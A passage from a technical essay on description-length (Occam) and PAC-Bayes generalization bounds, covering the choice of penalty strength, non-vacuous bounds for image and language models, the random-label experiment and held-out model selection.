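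λ = √( n / (ℓ(h*) + log n) ),

where the excess risk shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. For a 16-bit rule and 1,000 examples this gives λ = 6.2, close to the 6.7 of the square-root objective, although the unknown constant could shift the best value in practice. The learner does not know ℓ(h*), but any λ proportional to √n gives the same rate in n. Practitioners can also choose λ on held-out data.

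A penalty can also be too strong. Suppose the class has only a bad rule, with weight 0.9 and an error rate near one half, and a good rule, with weight 0.1 and error rate L*. The bad rule's description is 3.2 bits shorter. At λ = 10n, the penalty turns this difference into an advantage of 32 bits per example, while the good rule's better fit can save at most 1 bit per example. The learner therefore returns the bad rule at every sample size. Zhu and Srebro show that the worst-case limiting error is one half whenever λ stays above 10n. They leave open what happens between n/log n and 10n.

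For noisy problems, the Occam bound's λ of order √n is right in the worst case, and the two-part code's λ = 1 is too weak. McAllester's constant penalty does better than the two-part code because it counts errors instead of the bits needed to correct them. In the limit, its bound guarantees a true risk of at most L*/(1 − 1/(2c)), which for c = 5 is 11.1% when the best rule errs on 10%. With this objective, Zhu and Srebro's bad rules can keep the learner's true risk at 10.9%. A fixed c is therefore not consistent either, but at c = 5 the excess stays below about a ninth of L*, even when L* is tiny. To remove the excess, c must grow with n. The c that minimises McAllester's bound grows roughly like √(n·R̂(h)), which stays small for a rule with almost no training errors.

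### Why noise matters

If some rule with a finite score makes no errors, H(L*) is zero and every fixed λ above zero is consistent. With noise, the best rule needs about n·H(L*) bits of corrections, and a rule that fits the sample perfectly by chance is selected instead if λ times its description length is less than that. How easily this happens depends on the kind of noise.

Suppose the assumption behind the Bayesian reading of the two-part code holds, some rule h* generates the labels, and noise flips 10% of them regardless of the input. To fit every label, another rule must disagree with h* on exactly the flipped examples. A rule has the best chance of doing this, 2^(−n·H(0.1)), if it disagrees with h* on a random 10% of inputs. For 1,000 examples, the number identifying a rule that fits every label this way takes about 469 bits, nearly the same as the corrections to h*. In Zhu and Srebro's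 construction, a rule that fit every label by chance needed only 322 bits, because the bad rules' mistakes were independent of the good rule's.

So when the noise model is correct, h* nearly ties at λ = 1 instead of losing. Zhu and Srebro note that the two-part code is then consistent on each problem, which follows from Barron and Cover's analysis. However, the rate of convergence depends on the problem, and no sample size is large enough for all priors and distributions at once. The error on the worst problem at each sample size stays strictly above L* but tends to at most 2L*(1−L*). For L* = 10% this bound is 18%, which is the true risk of a rule that disagrees with h* on a random 10% of inputs. Zhu and Srebro leave open whether the bound is tight and what happens at other values of λ.

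Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression*, study a related case in which the correct model is always available. A learner predicts a sequence one symbol at a time, and before each prediction it picks a probability model whose penalised code length is within C bits of the shortest. Over an endless sequence, the total squared error of the predictions is finite if λ is at least 1, but can be infinite if λ is below 1.

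The search for a short model need not be perfect, but a stronger penalty λ makes the guarantee less sensitive to mistakes in it. If the search may return a model up to C bits worse than the best one, the limit on total error contains the factor λ·2^(C/λ). For C = 10, this factor is 1,024 at λ = 1 and 20 at λ = 10. If the allowed slack is a percentage of the code length instead of a fixed number of bits, no λ is safe, because the slack grows with the sequence and a wrong model can remain acceptable indefinitely.

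Real noise is rarely as uniform across examples as the Bayesian reading assumes. The teacher would expect more surprises among students near the pass mark than among those at the top. In a variant of Grünwald and Langford's problem, rule 0 is the best possible predictor but makes all its mistakes on the hard examples, and the two-part code fails as before. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when, as here, it does not contain the process that produced the data.

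A better prior over rules would not fix this. The failure persists even when Grünwald and Langford draw the learning problem at random so that each rule is the best one with exactly the probability the prior assigns to it. Letting all the rules vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities, does not help either. The error rate of this full Bayesian prediction can stay near 26% when the best rule errs on 20% of cases.

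*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) extends the worst-case limits to randomised predictors and continuous priors. The learner it studies returns the distribution Q that minimises n·H(R̂(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖P), and its limits are the same as in the table. At λ = 1, this amounts to estimating the noise level from the data and then applying Bayes' theorem. Any other λ corresponds to adding a prior on the noise level that changes with the sample size n. For λ above 1, this prior favours high noise levels, and more strongly as n grows. Any prior on the noise level that stays fixed as n grows behaves like λ = 1 in the limit. For the full Bayesian posterior, the paper proves that the worst-case error is at least the λ = 1 limit, but does not prove a matching upper bound.

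### The shortest program that fits noisy data

When λ is near zero, the worst-case learner ends up wrong almost all the time, but one that picks the shortest computer program fitting every noisy label does far better. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, prove that if random noise flips a fraction L* of the labels of a computable rule, this program's true risk tends to 2L*(1−L*), or 18% for L* = 10%. For any other kind of noise, its risk ends up no higher than 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), or 28% for the same L*. The proof assumes that the same input never appears with two different labels.

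The reason is that a program can correct a good rule's mistakes in few bits. It could store every input that the rule gets wrong, which for 100 mistakes and 64-bit inputs takes 6,400 bits. But it only has to give the right answers on the sample, not record which inputs were in it. It can therefore use a numbered list of random functions, each of which flips the rule's answer on about 10% of all inputs. A given function flips exactly the 100 wrong answers among 1,000 examples with probability 2^(−469), so a list of somewhat more than 2^469 functions will probably contain one that does. The program can then state that function's number in about 469 bits.

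The good rule plus its patch is therefore about as long as the two-part code for the good rule, and the shortest program that fits the data cannot be longer. This limit on its length keeps its true risk at or below 28%. Because of the patch, the chosen function also flips 10% of the good rule's answers on new inputs, most of them correct, which accounts for the 18%. In Zhu and Srebro's worst case, by contrast, the class contains no patched versions of the good rule, so only bad rules can fit every label.

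The damage also depends on where the noise is. If the labels are coin tosses on 20% of inputs and predictable on the rest, no rule can get the error below 10%, and the shortest fitting program also reaches 10%. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether any kind of noise can raise the risk above 2L*(1−L*).

The program in the proof finds the list of functions by trying every possible list, which takes impractically long. The proof therefore does not cover learners that look for the shortest program with a reasonable running time, or for the smallest neural network that fits the data.

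### What the worst case means for a particular prior

The upper limits hold for every prior, so they apply to whichever code the designer chose. The lower limits are weaker, because each requires only one bad combination of prior and data. Zhu and Srebro call their result a baseline and note that for many specific priors overfitting is tempered or even benign at λ = 0.

The bad combinations need many rules with fairly short descriptions. In Grünwald and Langford's construction, rule number k has a score of about log₂ k bits, nearly the smallest that the Kraft condition allows. If the score is d·log₂ k instead, their argument shows the learner getting stuck only at error rates below H(μ)/(2d), where μ is the best rule's error rate and H is the binary entropy in bits. When μ is 10%, the learner can still be stuck at almost 12% error with d = 2, but the argument no longer gives a bad outcome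 with d = 3. For any fixed d, the argument applies again once μ is low enough.

The failure also can't persist in a finite class, or in one with a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. But in a finite class the failure may last until there is a great deal of data. Grünwald and Langford note that if their class is cut off at M rules, Bayesian learning does worse than minimising the Occam bound when there are fewer than log₂ M examples. For a class as large as the billion-weight networks of the first section, log₂ M is 16 billion.

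The choice of code for the rules can matter as much as λ. Grünwald and Langford recall an experiment by Kearns and colleagues in which the two-part code performed badly. Other researchers later blamed the code, which had ignored the precision of the parameters, and reported good results with a different one.

Choosing λ for the worst case slows learning when the data are easier. Suppose one rule has a 128-bit description and makes no mistakes, and another has a 4-bit description and errs on 10% of examples. At λ = 1 the learner switches to the perfect rule after about 265 examples, when the bits needed to correct the simple rule's errors exceed the 124 extra bits in the perfect rule's description. At λ = √n it switches only after about 70,000 examples.

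## How loose the bound is for real models

Suppose a network has one million parameters at 32 bits each, and someone trains it on 60,000 labelled images. Its description is 32 million bits long, so the complexity term of the Occam bound is

√( 32,000,000 × ln 2 / 120,000 ) ≈ 13.6.

This makes the bound vacuous. With this code, it would take about 11 million images to bring the term down to 1.

The length of the labels is a useful yardstick. If there are ten classes, a plain list of the 60,000 labels takes about 200,000 bits, so the network's description is 160 times as long as the list of answers. For a rule with no training errors, we can make the comparison exact by keeping the factor (1 − p)ⁿ from the realisable bound instead of replacing it with e^(−np). The bound is then

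R(h) ≤ 1 − e^(−A(h)/n).

With C classes, listing the n training labels takes n·log₂ C bits. If a network fits those labels perfectly and its description is that long, the bound on its error is 1 − 1/C (plus a tiny amount for δ), which is the error rate of guessing. The bound is therefore useful only if the network's description is shorter than the list of labels.

### Where the slack comes from

Some of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a loss as variable as a coin toss even when the network is almost always right. The KL form removes much of this. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, studied a network with a training error of 2.8% and a KL divergence from the prior of 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. With 55,000 examples, the square-root form would bound its true error at about 24%, while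 the KL form gives 16.1%. They still trained with the square-root form, because the gradient of the KL form is close to zero when the complexity is large.

The union bound is wasteful too. It adds up the failure probabilities of two nearly identical networks as if the networks always failed on different samples. PAC-Bayes avoids some of this waste, as it did for the labels of the teacher's empty bins. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed an image classifier to 452 KB and then added random noise to its non-zero weights at each prediction. The noise did little harm to accuracy, and it cut the complexity by 102 KB. (KB here means 8,192 bits.)

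Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, but a code for weights treats each as a different hypothesis. Reordering the 600 hidden units of a one-layer network doesn't change its predictions, so every function has up to 600! equivalent settings. A code that treated these as one hypothesis would save at most log₂(600!), or about 4,700 bits. That is negligible compared with the 15 million bits needed to store such a network at 32-bit precision, but large compared with the 7,400 bits in Dziugaite and Roy's bound. They judged it infeasible to count the equivalent settings directly. Instead they centred the prior on the random initial weights, since training is unlikely to undo the arbitrary ordering those weights set up. This gave much better bounds than a prior centred on zero.

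That choice also helps with the last source of slack, a prior that doesn't account for the solutions training tends to reach. A designer can move the prior closer to those solutions by starting from a network trained on other data, or by using part of the training data to choose the prior. The second option makes the bound much lower but changes what it explains, as the CIFAR-10 results below show.

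### Bounds for image classifiers

Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes bounds to very small networks in 2002. Alquier, in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), credits Dziugaite and Roy with the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. Dziugaite and Roy's networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then gave every weight its own amount of random noise and adjusted both the weights and the noise to lower the bound. The bounds on the noisy networks' error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The noisy networks were wrong on about 3.2% to 3.5% of test images, and the original networks on 1.3% to 1.8%.

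The bound was therefore five to seven times too high, but it grew slowly with network size, from 17.0% at 326,000 parameters to 22.3% at 2.4 million. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the size of the weights, related to the norm bounds that lead to weight decay. This second bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data. A penalty strong enough to keep it below 1 left training errors of 20% to 30%, and the bound was still no better than guessing.

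Zhou and colleagues used existing tools for making networks smaller. They removed all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in a digit classifier, rounded the rest to 16 possible values and encoded the positions of the remaining weights. For ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they pruned 67% of a small network designed for phones. The pruned network was wrong on 40% of validation images, and the bound on the error rate was 96.5%. Even this bound required a sharper inequality than the square-root form, which would have put the noisy network's true risk above 120%, given its 35% error on the training images.

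Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built the short description into training. They wrote the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers, with d much smaller than D. Training changes only w. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from a shared random seed, so the description contains only the rounded values of w, the rounding levels and choices such as d. This compressed far better than pruning. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pruned network still took 57.8 KB. The 50,000 training labels take only about 20 KB, so its bound was 100%. The network trained through w took 1.2 KB and had a bound of 58.2%.

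| Source | Data | Training examples | Complexity | Bound on error | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 55,000 | 0.9 KB | 16.1% | 50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 60,000 | 6.2 KB | 46% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 60,000 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 90% |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 90% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.2 million | 350 KB | 96.5% | 99.9% |
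| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 1.2 million | 46 KB | about 94% | 99.9% |

Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%. The starting network counts as part of the decoder, so the guarantee covers only the later training. When Lotfi and colleagues used part of the CIFAR-10 training data to choose the starting weights θ₀, the bound fell to 16.6%, but nearly all the learning had happened before the training that the bound covers. They found that testing the network trained on that first part on the remaining data, with an ordinary Hoeffding margin, gave bounds as good as or better than those in earlier work with data-dependent priors. They conclude that a bound with a data-dependent prior explains little about why training works.

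### The original network and its compressed copy

Every bound in the table is for a modified network, with noisy weights, pruned weights or weights confined to a small subspace. The network that people would deploy is usually a different one. If the loss is right or wrong, there is a simple way to get from one to the other. Whenever the original is wrong about an input, either the copy is wrong too or the two disagree. So

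R(original) ≤ R(copy) + D,

where D is the probability that they disagree on a new input. Estimating D takes fresh inputs but no labels.

This works well if compression hardly changes the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a copy whose predictions had changed a lot. Given the 58.2% bound and the 1.2 KB compressed size, the KL form implies that the copy misclassified about a third of its training images. An ordinary network that fits all the training images would disagree with it on at least that third. If they disagree as often on new images, the bound on the ordinary network's error is about 90%, the same as random guessing. Its actual test error is usually below 10%.

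*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* responds to this kind of objection by noting that networks trained in a small subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals. That is true for a large enough subspace, but the subspace that minimises the bound is smaller, because each extra number in w makes the description longer. Lotfi and colleagues left open whether the performance of compressed models can bound that of uncompressed ones.

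### Language models

A bound for text also has to account for the dependent words and unbounded loss described earlier. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) handled the dependence by treating each document as one example. To bound the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the uniform part has weight 0.1 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), no token can have a probability below about 1 in 500,000, so the loss on any token is at most 19 bits. However, the loss on a token the model correctly predicted with certainty rises from zero to 0.15 bits.

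The bounds for language models come from versions of GPT-2 (2019) trained inside a small subspace of a *low-rank* parameterisation, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. In a variant where the examples are fixed-length sequences of text, the bound on next-token prediction error was 96.17%, compared with 99.99% for guessing. The bound on the loss was 12.09 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The smallest GPT-2 with ordinary training has a loss of about 4.5 bits on similar web text. The sequence-level guarantee applies to sequences drawn from one fixed dataset, not to newly written documents. The bounds improved with model size, whereas the 2022 image bounds were better for networks with fewer parameters.

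A later paper by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counts every token as an example, which makes n far larger. Because tokens are not independent, it uses an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for models with billions of parameters. But they limit the expected loss on next tokens redrawn after each context in the training text, so a low bound does not guarantee that the model will do well on new contexts.

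In 2025 Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues derived a bound that also uses the variance of the loss, which is small when most tokens are easy to predict. They applied it to models that follow the *Chinchilla* scaling rule, which implies roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the opening example had 17 parameters per image. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model stored at 16 bits per parameter has 0.8 bits of description per token, so the complexity term for an error rate is 0.53. At 4 bits per parameter it is 0.26. The term stays the same as the model and its data grow together, and no special subspace is necessary. Finzi and colleagues find that larger models also have a lower loss variance and lose less when their weights are rounded, so the bounds improve with scale.

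### Newer uses of short descriptions

The bounds are tightest when the description covers only a small part of the model. For example, Lamb and colleagues adapted a safety model with only 80 bits, which would give a complexity term of about 0.05 with 10,000 labelled examples.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research. Such an agent can overfit a validation set by trying many models and keeping whichever scores best on it, as the first section described. But if the final model depends on the validation data only through a message from a list fixed in advance, its description length is at most log₂ of the number of possible messages, however large the model is. A message of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 166 bits, which gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points with 50,000 validation examples.

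On CIFAR-10, the measure that Yang and colleagues compute from the labels sent during training tracked overfitting far better than an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the data. That estimate's correlation with the gap between training and test loss was only 0.25. They also prove a bound for a fixed test set, but it is always vacuous. Its prior has to cover every way of splitting the data into training and test sets, so each description must also specify the split. The allowed failure probability for any one description is therefore less than 1 divided by the number of splits. But if a network is wrong on every test example, the chance that a random split puts all the test examples among its errors is at least 1 divided by that same number, so the theorem can never rule out such a network. The measure's high correlation is evidence that it tracks overfitting on the networks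 they tested, but it comes with no guarantee.

### Random labels

In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues published an experiment that made many researchers doubt the whole theory. They trained ordinary networks on standard image datasets whose labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks still reached almost zero training error, and training took only modestly longer. With ten classes, a network trained on random labels has a true error rate of 90%, but the same design generalises well when trained on the same number of examples with the real labels.

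Any bound on test error that depends only on the hypothesis class, the sample size and the training error must be the same for the real and random labels, because all three are the same. To be valid on the random labels, the bound must be at least 90%, which makes it useless on the real ones. The VC dimension gives a bound of this kind, as does *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random labels and is close to its maximum here.

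The Occam bound also depends on which hypothesis the learner returns, so it can differ between true and random labels. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, random labels raised the divergence from the prior from 5,144 nats to 201,131, and the error bound rose from 16.1% to above 100%. Lotfi and colleagues got a bound of 100% for every subspace they tried on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Zhou and colleagues found that all their networks could lose half their weights without harm, even those trained on purely random labels. With heavier pruning, networks trained on noisier labels lost training accuracy sooner.

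Choosing a better code can't change this result. A network that fits every training label describes those labels to anyone who has the images. By the scarcity argument, almost no random list of 50,000 labels has a description much shorter than 166,000 bits, so the description of a network that fits such a list is almost never much shorter than that either. The calculation at the start of this section then gives a bound of about 90%, which is the true error rate.

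Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure of generalisation must distinguish real labels from random ones. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues that description-length bounds pass this test and existed decades before their random-label experiment, so deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. Its remedy for overfitting is a flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simple members. For example, if the penalty on each coefficient of a degree-150 polynomial rises steeply with the degree of its term, the polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can also pass through every point of pure noise. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce the experiment's results on partly random CIFAR-10 labels.

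This does resolve the apparent contradiction, because a large class can still give a good guarantee for some of its members. A stronger claim has less support. Wilson calls the bounds surprisingly tight and cites 16.6% on CIFAR-10, but that bound uses training data to choose the prior. Without that step it is 58.2%. The bound also assumes that training returned a compressible network. Wilson suggests this happens because such networks occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that overfit. As evidence, Wilson cites experiments in which people drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. Why larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly remains, in Wilson's words, "a fascinating open question".

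Suzuki and Wang instead explain the random-label experiment by how spread out the data is. Their bound measures this spread with *Rényi entropy*, which is higher when the labels are random. With ten classes, each image can then have any of ten equally likely labels, so there are ten times as many possible distinct examples. They also prove that if the labels could follow any pattern, a learner needs a number of examples on the order of the exponential of this entropy.

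That number is roughly how many distinct examples the distribution effectively contains. A sample of 50,000 photographs contains 1.25 billion pairs, so if almost none of those pairs are exact copies, the distribution must contain billions of distinct images. The bound is therefore vacuous for image classifiers on real labels as well as random ones. It shows that model size alone can't cause unlimited overfitting, but it can't explain why networks do well on unseen inputs.

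### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Better codes could make these bounds tighter, but only for some problems. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the class is large relative to the sample, no bound calculated from the training set and the returned hypothesis can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

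The first section's birthday example, with its 2n students, shows why. Toss a coin for each student to choose one assignment of even and odd birthdays, and consider two cases:

- The birthdays really follow this assignment, and the learner ignores the data and always returns it. Its true risk is zero.
- The birthdays are separate coin tosses, and the learner returns a random assignment that agrees with the n examples in the sample. Its expected true risk is at least a quarter.

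In both cases, an observer sees a random sample of students and a random assignment that agrees with it. The observer can't tell the cases apart, so any bound calculated from the sample and the assignment behaves the same in both. A bound that is reliable in the second case must usually be about a quarter or more, which is far too high in the first.

This theorem applies to the Occam bound. With equal weights, each assignment has a score of 2n bits and the bound is 75% in both cases. A designer could give one assignment a short codeword, which would make the bound tight whenever that assignment is right and slightly looser for the others. But the Kraft condition allows this for only a few assignments.

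The theorem does not apply to bounds that use more information. A test on fresh examples is tight for every learner and every distribution, since the learner never saw those examples. Someone who knows that the first learner ignores its data can treat the whole training set as fresh and estimate the learner's error correctly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm is accurate on certain families of problems, no bound that uses knowledge of the algorithm in this way can be tight for it on every distribution. A bound can still be tight if it relies on an assumption about the data, or if it only has to be tight for the algorithms and data that people use in practice.

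## What a loose bound does and does not justify

A loose bound is less reliable for choosing between rules than as a guarantee for one rule. Even if the bound holds for every rule, the rule with the lowest bound may not have the lowest true risk.

Suppose the teacher eventually sees enough students to measure the true risks of the 8-bin and 64-bin rules:

| Bins | Training error | True risk | Complexity term | Occam bound |
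|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.204 |
| 64 | 0.080 | 0.100 | 0.214 | 0.294 |

Both bounds hold, but minimising the bound selects the 8-bin rule, which makes 25 more mistakes per thousand students than the 64-bin rule. A two-sided version of the theorem places the true risk of the 8-bin rule between 3.4% and 20.6%, and that of the 64-bin rule between 0% and 29.5%. These ranges overlap, so the theorem does not determine which rule is better.

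The oracle inequality also holds but gives little information here. The best 8-bin rule has a true risk of at most 12.5%, so the inequality bounds the returned rule's risk by 12.5 + 8.4 + 3.9 = 24.8%, and both rules in the table are well below that.

Moving from 64 bins to 8 tightens the teacher's bound by 9 percentage points but raises the true risk by 2.5. This is a problem for arguments that treat a tighter bound as an improvement in itself. Prada and colleagues, for instance, argue that their training method gives tighter risk bounds than ordinary gradient descent.

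### Harmless and harmful slack

Call the difference between a rule's bound and its true risk its *slack*. If ĥ has the lowest bound, then R(ĥ) + slack(ĥ) ≤ R(h) + slack(h) for every other rule h, and therefore

R(ĥ) − R(h) ≤ slack(h) − slack(ĥ).

Only differences in slack can lead the learner to a worse rule. Adding 0.5 to both bounds in the table would make them worse than guessing but would not change their order. The slack is 0.079 for the 8-bin rule and 0.194 for the 64-bin rule, and this difference makes the wrong choice possible.

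Slack can also be *proportional* to the complexity term. Suppose the gap between true risk and training error is the same fraction ρ of that term for every rule. Minimising R̂(h) + ρ·ε(h) then gives the best rule. The argument that led from the square root to a linear penalty works for any ρ, so the best rule is still on the regularisation path, and the learner's only error is using the wrong λ. The teacher's figures nearly fit this pattern. With ρ = 0.1, the estimates are 0.128 and 0.101, close to the true risks, and the learner returns the 64-bin rule, as it does for any ρ below 0.31. But ρ can't be derived from the theorem, which only guarantees that the gap is unlikely to exceed the whole term.

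No choice of λ helps when slack is *uneven*, meaning that it differs between rules of the same length. Consider the rule that passes everyone above 39/64, or about 61%. Nowak's code needs 64 bins to express it, so its score is 128 bits, the same as that of the teacher's 64-bin rule. Suppose the pass mark has a training error and a true risk of 9%, while the teacher's rule has a training error of 8%, because it also fits some noise, and a true risk of 10%. The two penalties are equal at every λ, so the teacher's rule always beats the pass mark, which is therefore not on the path. The remedy is a different code, such as the combined code from earlier, which describes a pass mark of 61% in 8 bits.

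### The analyst's skill

Sutherland derives the square-root objective but also gives reasons not to use it. The inequalities behind the bound hold for almost any distribution, so they are usually conservative for a particular one, and a learner that minimises the bound favours simple rules too strongly. Some of the looseness comes from the proof. One standard step in bounds for larger classes introduces a factor of 2, but Sutherland and others showed that this factor can be essentially 1 for one regression problem.

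A further objection is that on easy problems, where some rule makes no errors, the correct margin shrinks like 1/n, but a learner that did not assume this from the start keeps using a margin of order 1/√n. If the teacher's 64-bin rule had made no training errors, its square-root bound would be 0.214, and the learner would still return the 8-bin rule, whose bound is 0.204. The realisable form would give the 64-bin rule a bound of 0.092, which is below even the 8-bin rule's training error of 0.12.

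The two calculations use the same data and scores and differ only in the inequality. Sutherland's most general complaint is that the learner's performance then depends on its designer's skill at theoretical analysis, whereas people would prefer an algorithm that works well regardless of that skill. Better analysis does not always help. With the training errors in the table, the KL form gives 18.1% for 8 bins and 24.4% for 64, and the learner still picks the worse rule.

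### Choosing λ on held-out data

The usual reply is that nobody has to take λ from the theorem. Sutherland describes the practical solution as trying many classes or algorithms and picking the best on a validation set. Suppose a learner trains one rule at each of 20 penalty strengths and then measures all 20 on 1,000 held-out examples. The rules are fixed before the learner sees those examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each with a failure allowance of 0.05/20. With probability at least 95%, no rule's true risk exceeds its held-out error by more than

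√( ln(20/0.05) / 2000 ) ≈ 0.055.

Comparing the chosen rule with the best of the 20 also requires the best rule's held-out error to be close to its true risk, which adds 0.039 to the margin. With probability at least 90%, the chosen rule's true risk is therefore within 9.4 percentage points of the best rule's.

This margin is an Occam bound for a class of 20 rules with a score of log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits each. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't change their order. It is also very loose. Given 1,000 further records, the 64-bin rule would make fewer mistakes than the 8-bin rule about 96% of the time, even if the two rules' mistakes were unrelated.

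The teacher could have trained on the held-out examples instead. If the teacher applied the Occam bound to all 2,000 records, the bound's complexity term would be below 0.055 only for rules shorter than 13 bits, and it would be 0.151 for the 64-bin rule.

Once the learner chooses λ this way, the Occam bound over the large class matters much less. The margin of 0.055 does not depend on ℓ(h) and would be the same for 20 dropout rates or 20 stopping times. Held-out data can only identify a good rule if the list of candidates contains one, and the Occam bound can still help show that it does. If the list includes the minimiser of the Occam bound and some short rule predicts well, the oracle inequality limits how bad the best candidate can be. Other methods with an oracle inequality can serve the same purpose.

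### Bound minimisation, two-part codes and validation compared

*An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1997) tests the three approaches on a problem much like the teacher's. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a rule may switch its prediction up to d times along that range. The correct rule divides the range into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, and noise flips 20% of the training labels. For each d, an algorithm finds the best-fitting rule, so the approaches differ only in how they choose d.

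The first method minimises a simplified form of a bound due to Vapnik,

R̂ + (d/n) × ( 1 + √(1 + R̂·n/d) ),

whose penalty is smaller when the training error is low. The full bound has an extra logarithmic factor, which Kearns and colleagues dropped because it made the method uncompetitive. The second is a two-part code, which minimises H(R̂) + H(d/n), where H is the binary entropy. The third trains on 90% of the examples and picks the rule with the fewest errors on the other 10%.

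The two-part code had the lowest true risk below about 1,000 examples, and bound minimisation had the lowest between about 1,000 and 2,500. Beyond that, all three methods performed about equally. Held-out selection was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the best at every sample size.

The two-part code did badly in the middle range because it fitted the noise. With 2,000 examples, a rule that matches every label needs about 676 switches and has a code length of 0.92 bits per example. The correct rule needs 100 switches, but the code must also list its mistakes, which takes 1.01 bits per example in total. With 4,000 examples the code lengths are 0.91 and 0.89 bits, so the learner chooses the correct rule. When noise flipped 40% of the labels, 15,000 examples were not enough for the learner to choose it. Bound minimisation erred in the other direction, returning rules with too few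 switches until it had about 1,500 examples.

Kearns and colleagues then tried to improve both methods by multiplying their penalties by a constant. Halving the penalty in the bound helped with small samples, but the learner then fitted noise in larger ones and took longer to recover than the two-part code had. Increasing the two-part code's penalty made it too reluctant to add switches. They caution that theirs is only one possible code.

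Theory supports the experimental result. Suppose held-out selection has n examples and holds out a fraction γ of them. On any problem, with probability at least 1−δ, its true risk is at most that of any other method trained on (1−γ)n examples, plus a term of order √(ln(n/δ)/(γn)). This holds for almost any other method that never picks a complexity larger than some fixed power of n. So held-out selection can do much worse than another method only when adding the held-out examples to that method's training set would have sharply reduced its risk.

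Penalties have no such guarantee. Consider any method that scores each d by a fixed function that increases with both the training error and d/n. Kearns and colleagues describe two problems on which it can't do well at once:

- In the noisy problem, the simplest rule is correct, but noise flips some labels, so training error falls steadily as d grows.
- In the hidden-rule problem, training error stays flat until d reaches n/2, where the correct rule first becomes available.

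A penalty weak enough to allow the complex rule in the hidden-rule problem also allows a rule that fits the noise in the noisy problem. With 40% noise in the noisy problem and a flat error of 12% in the hidden-rule problem, their argument implies an excess risk of about 12 percentage points or more on at least one of the two problems.

The Occam objective fails on the hidden-rule problem. If the correct rule takes n/2 bits for a sample of size n, its complexity term is √(ln 2/4), or about 0.42, however large n is, so the learner selects a short rule that errs 12% of the time. Held-out selection can succeed on both problems because it estimates each candidate's true risk directly. Kearns and colleagues concede that they tuned the problems to the sample size and that the hidden-rule problem is extreme.

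### Estimating the constant from the training data

Statisticians can also set the constant without held-out data. Suppose a regression model has D adjustable coefficients and the noise in the n measurements has variance σ². By fitting noise, each extra coefficient lowers the average squared training error by about σ²/n and raises the true error by about the same amount. A penalty of 2σ²D/n corrects for both effects.

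If the penalty is below σ²D/n, it does not cancel the drop in training error, and the learner keeps choosing the largest models. The ideal penalty is about twice this minimum. This is the *slope heuristic*, which *Data-driven calibration of penalties for least-squares regression* (2008) credits to Birgé and Massart. A user can apply it without knowing σ² by lowering the penalty constant until the selected model suddenly becomes much larger, then doubling the constant at that point.

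The heuristic corrects proportional slack, provided the penalty already has the right shape. Kearns and colleagues' experiments are not direct evidence against it, because they used one multiplier at every sample size, whereas the heuristic estimates a new one from each sample. Their theorem does not cover it either, because the heuristic uses the change in training error over the whole range of d.

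The slope heuristic's guarantees are narrow. In 2008 the only proofs were for least-squares regression. Arlot (2019), in *Rejoinder on: Minimal penalties and the slope heuristics*, showed that the method is still justified when every model is wrong, if the noise is Gaussian and all the large models are wrong by the same amount. These proofs do not cover classifiers with a description-length penalty.

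### Penalising the right quantity

Tuning λ can't correct uneven slack, because that slack depends on the complexity measure. The case for description length here rests on experiments such as those of Abudy and colleagues, who compared it with the L1 and squared penalties on six artificial languages.

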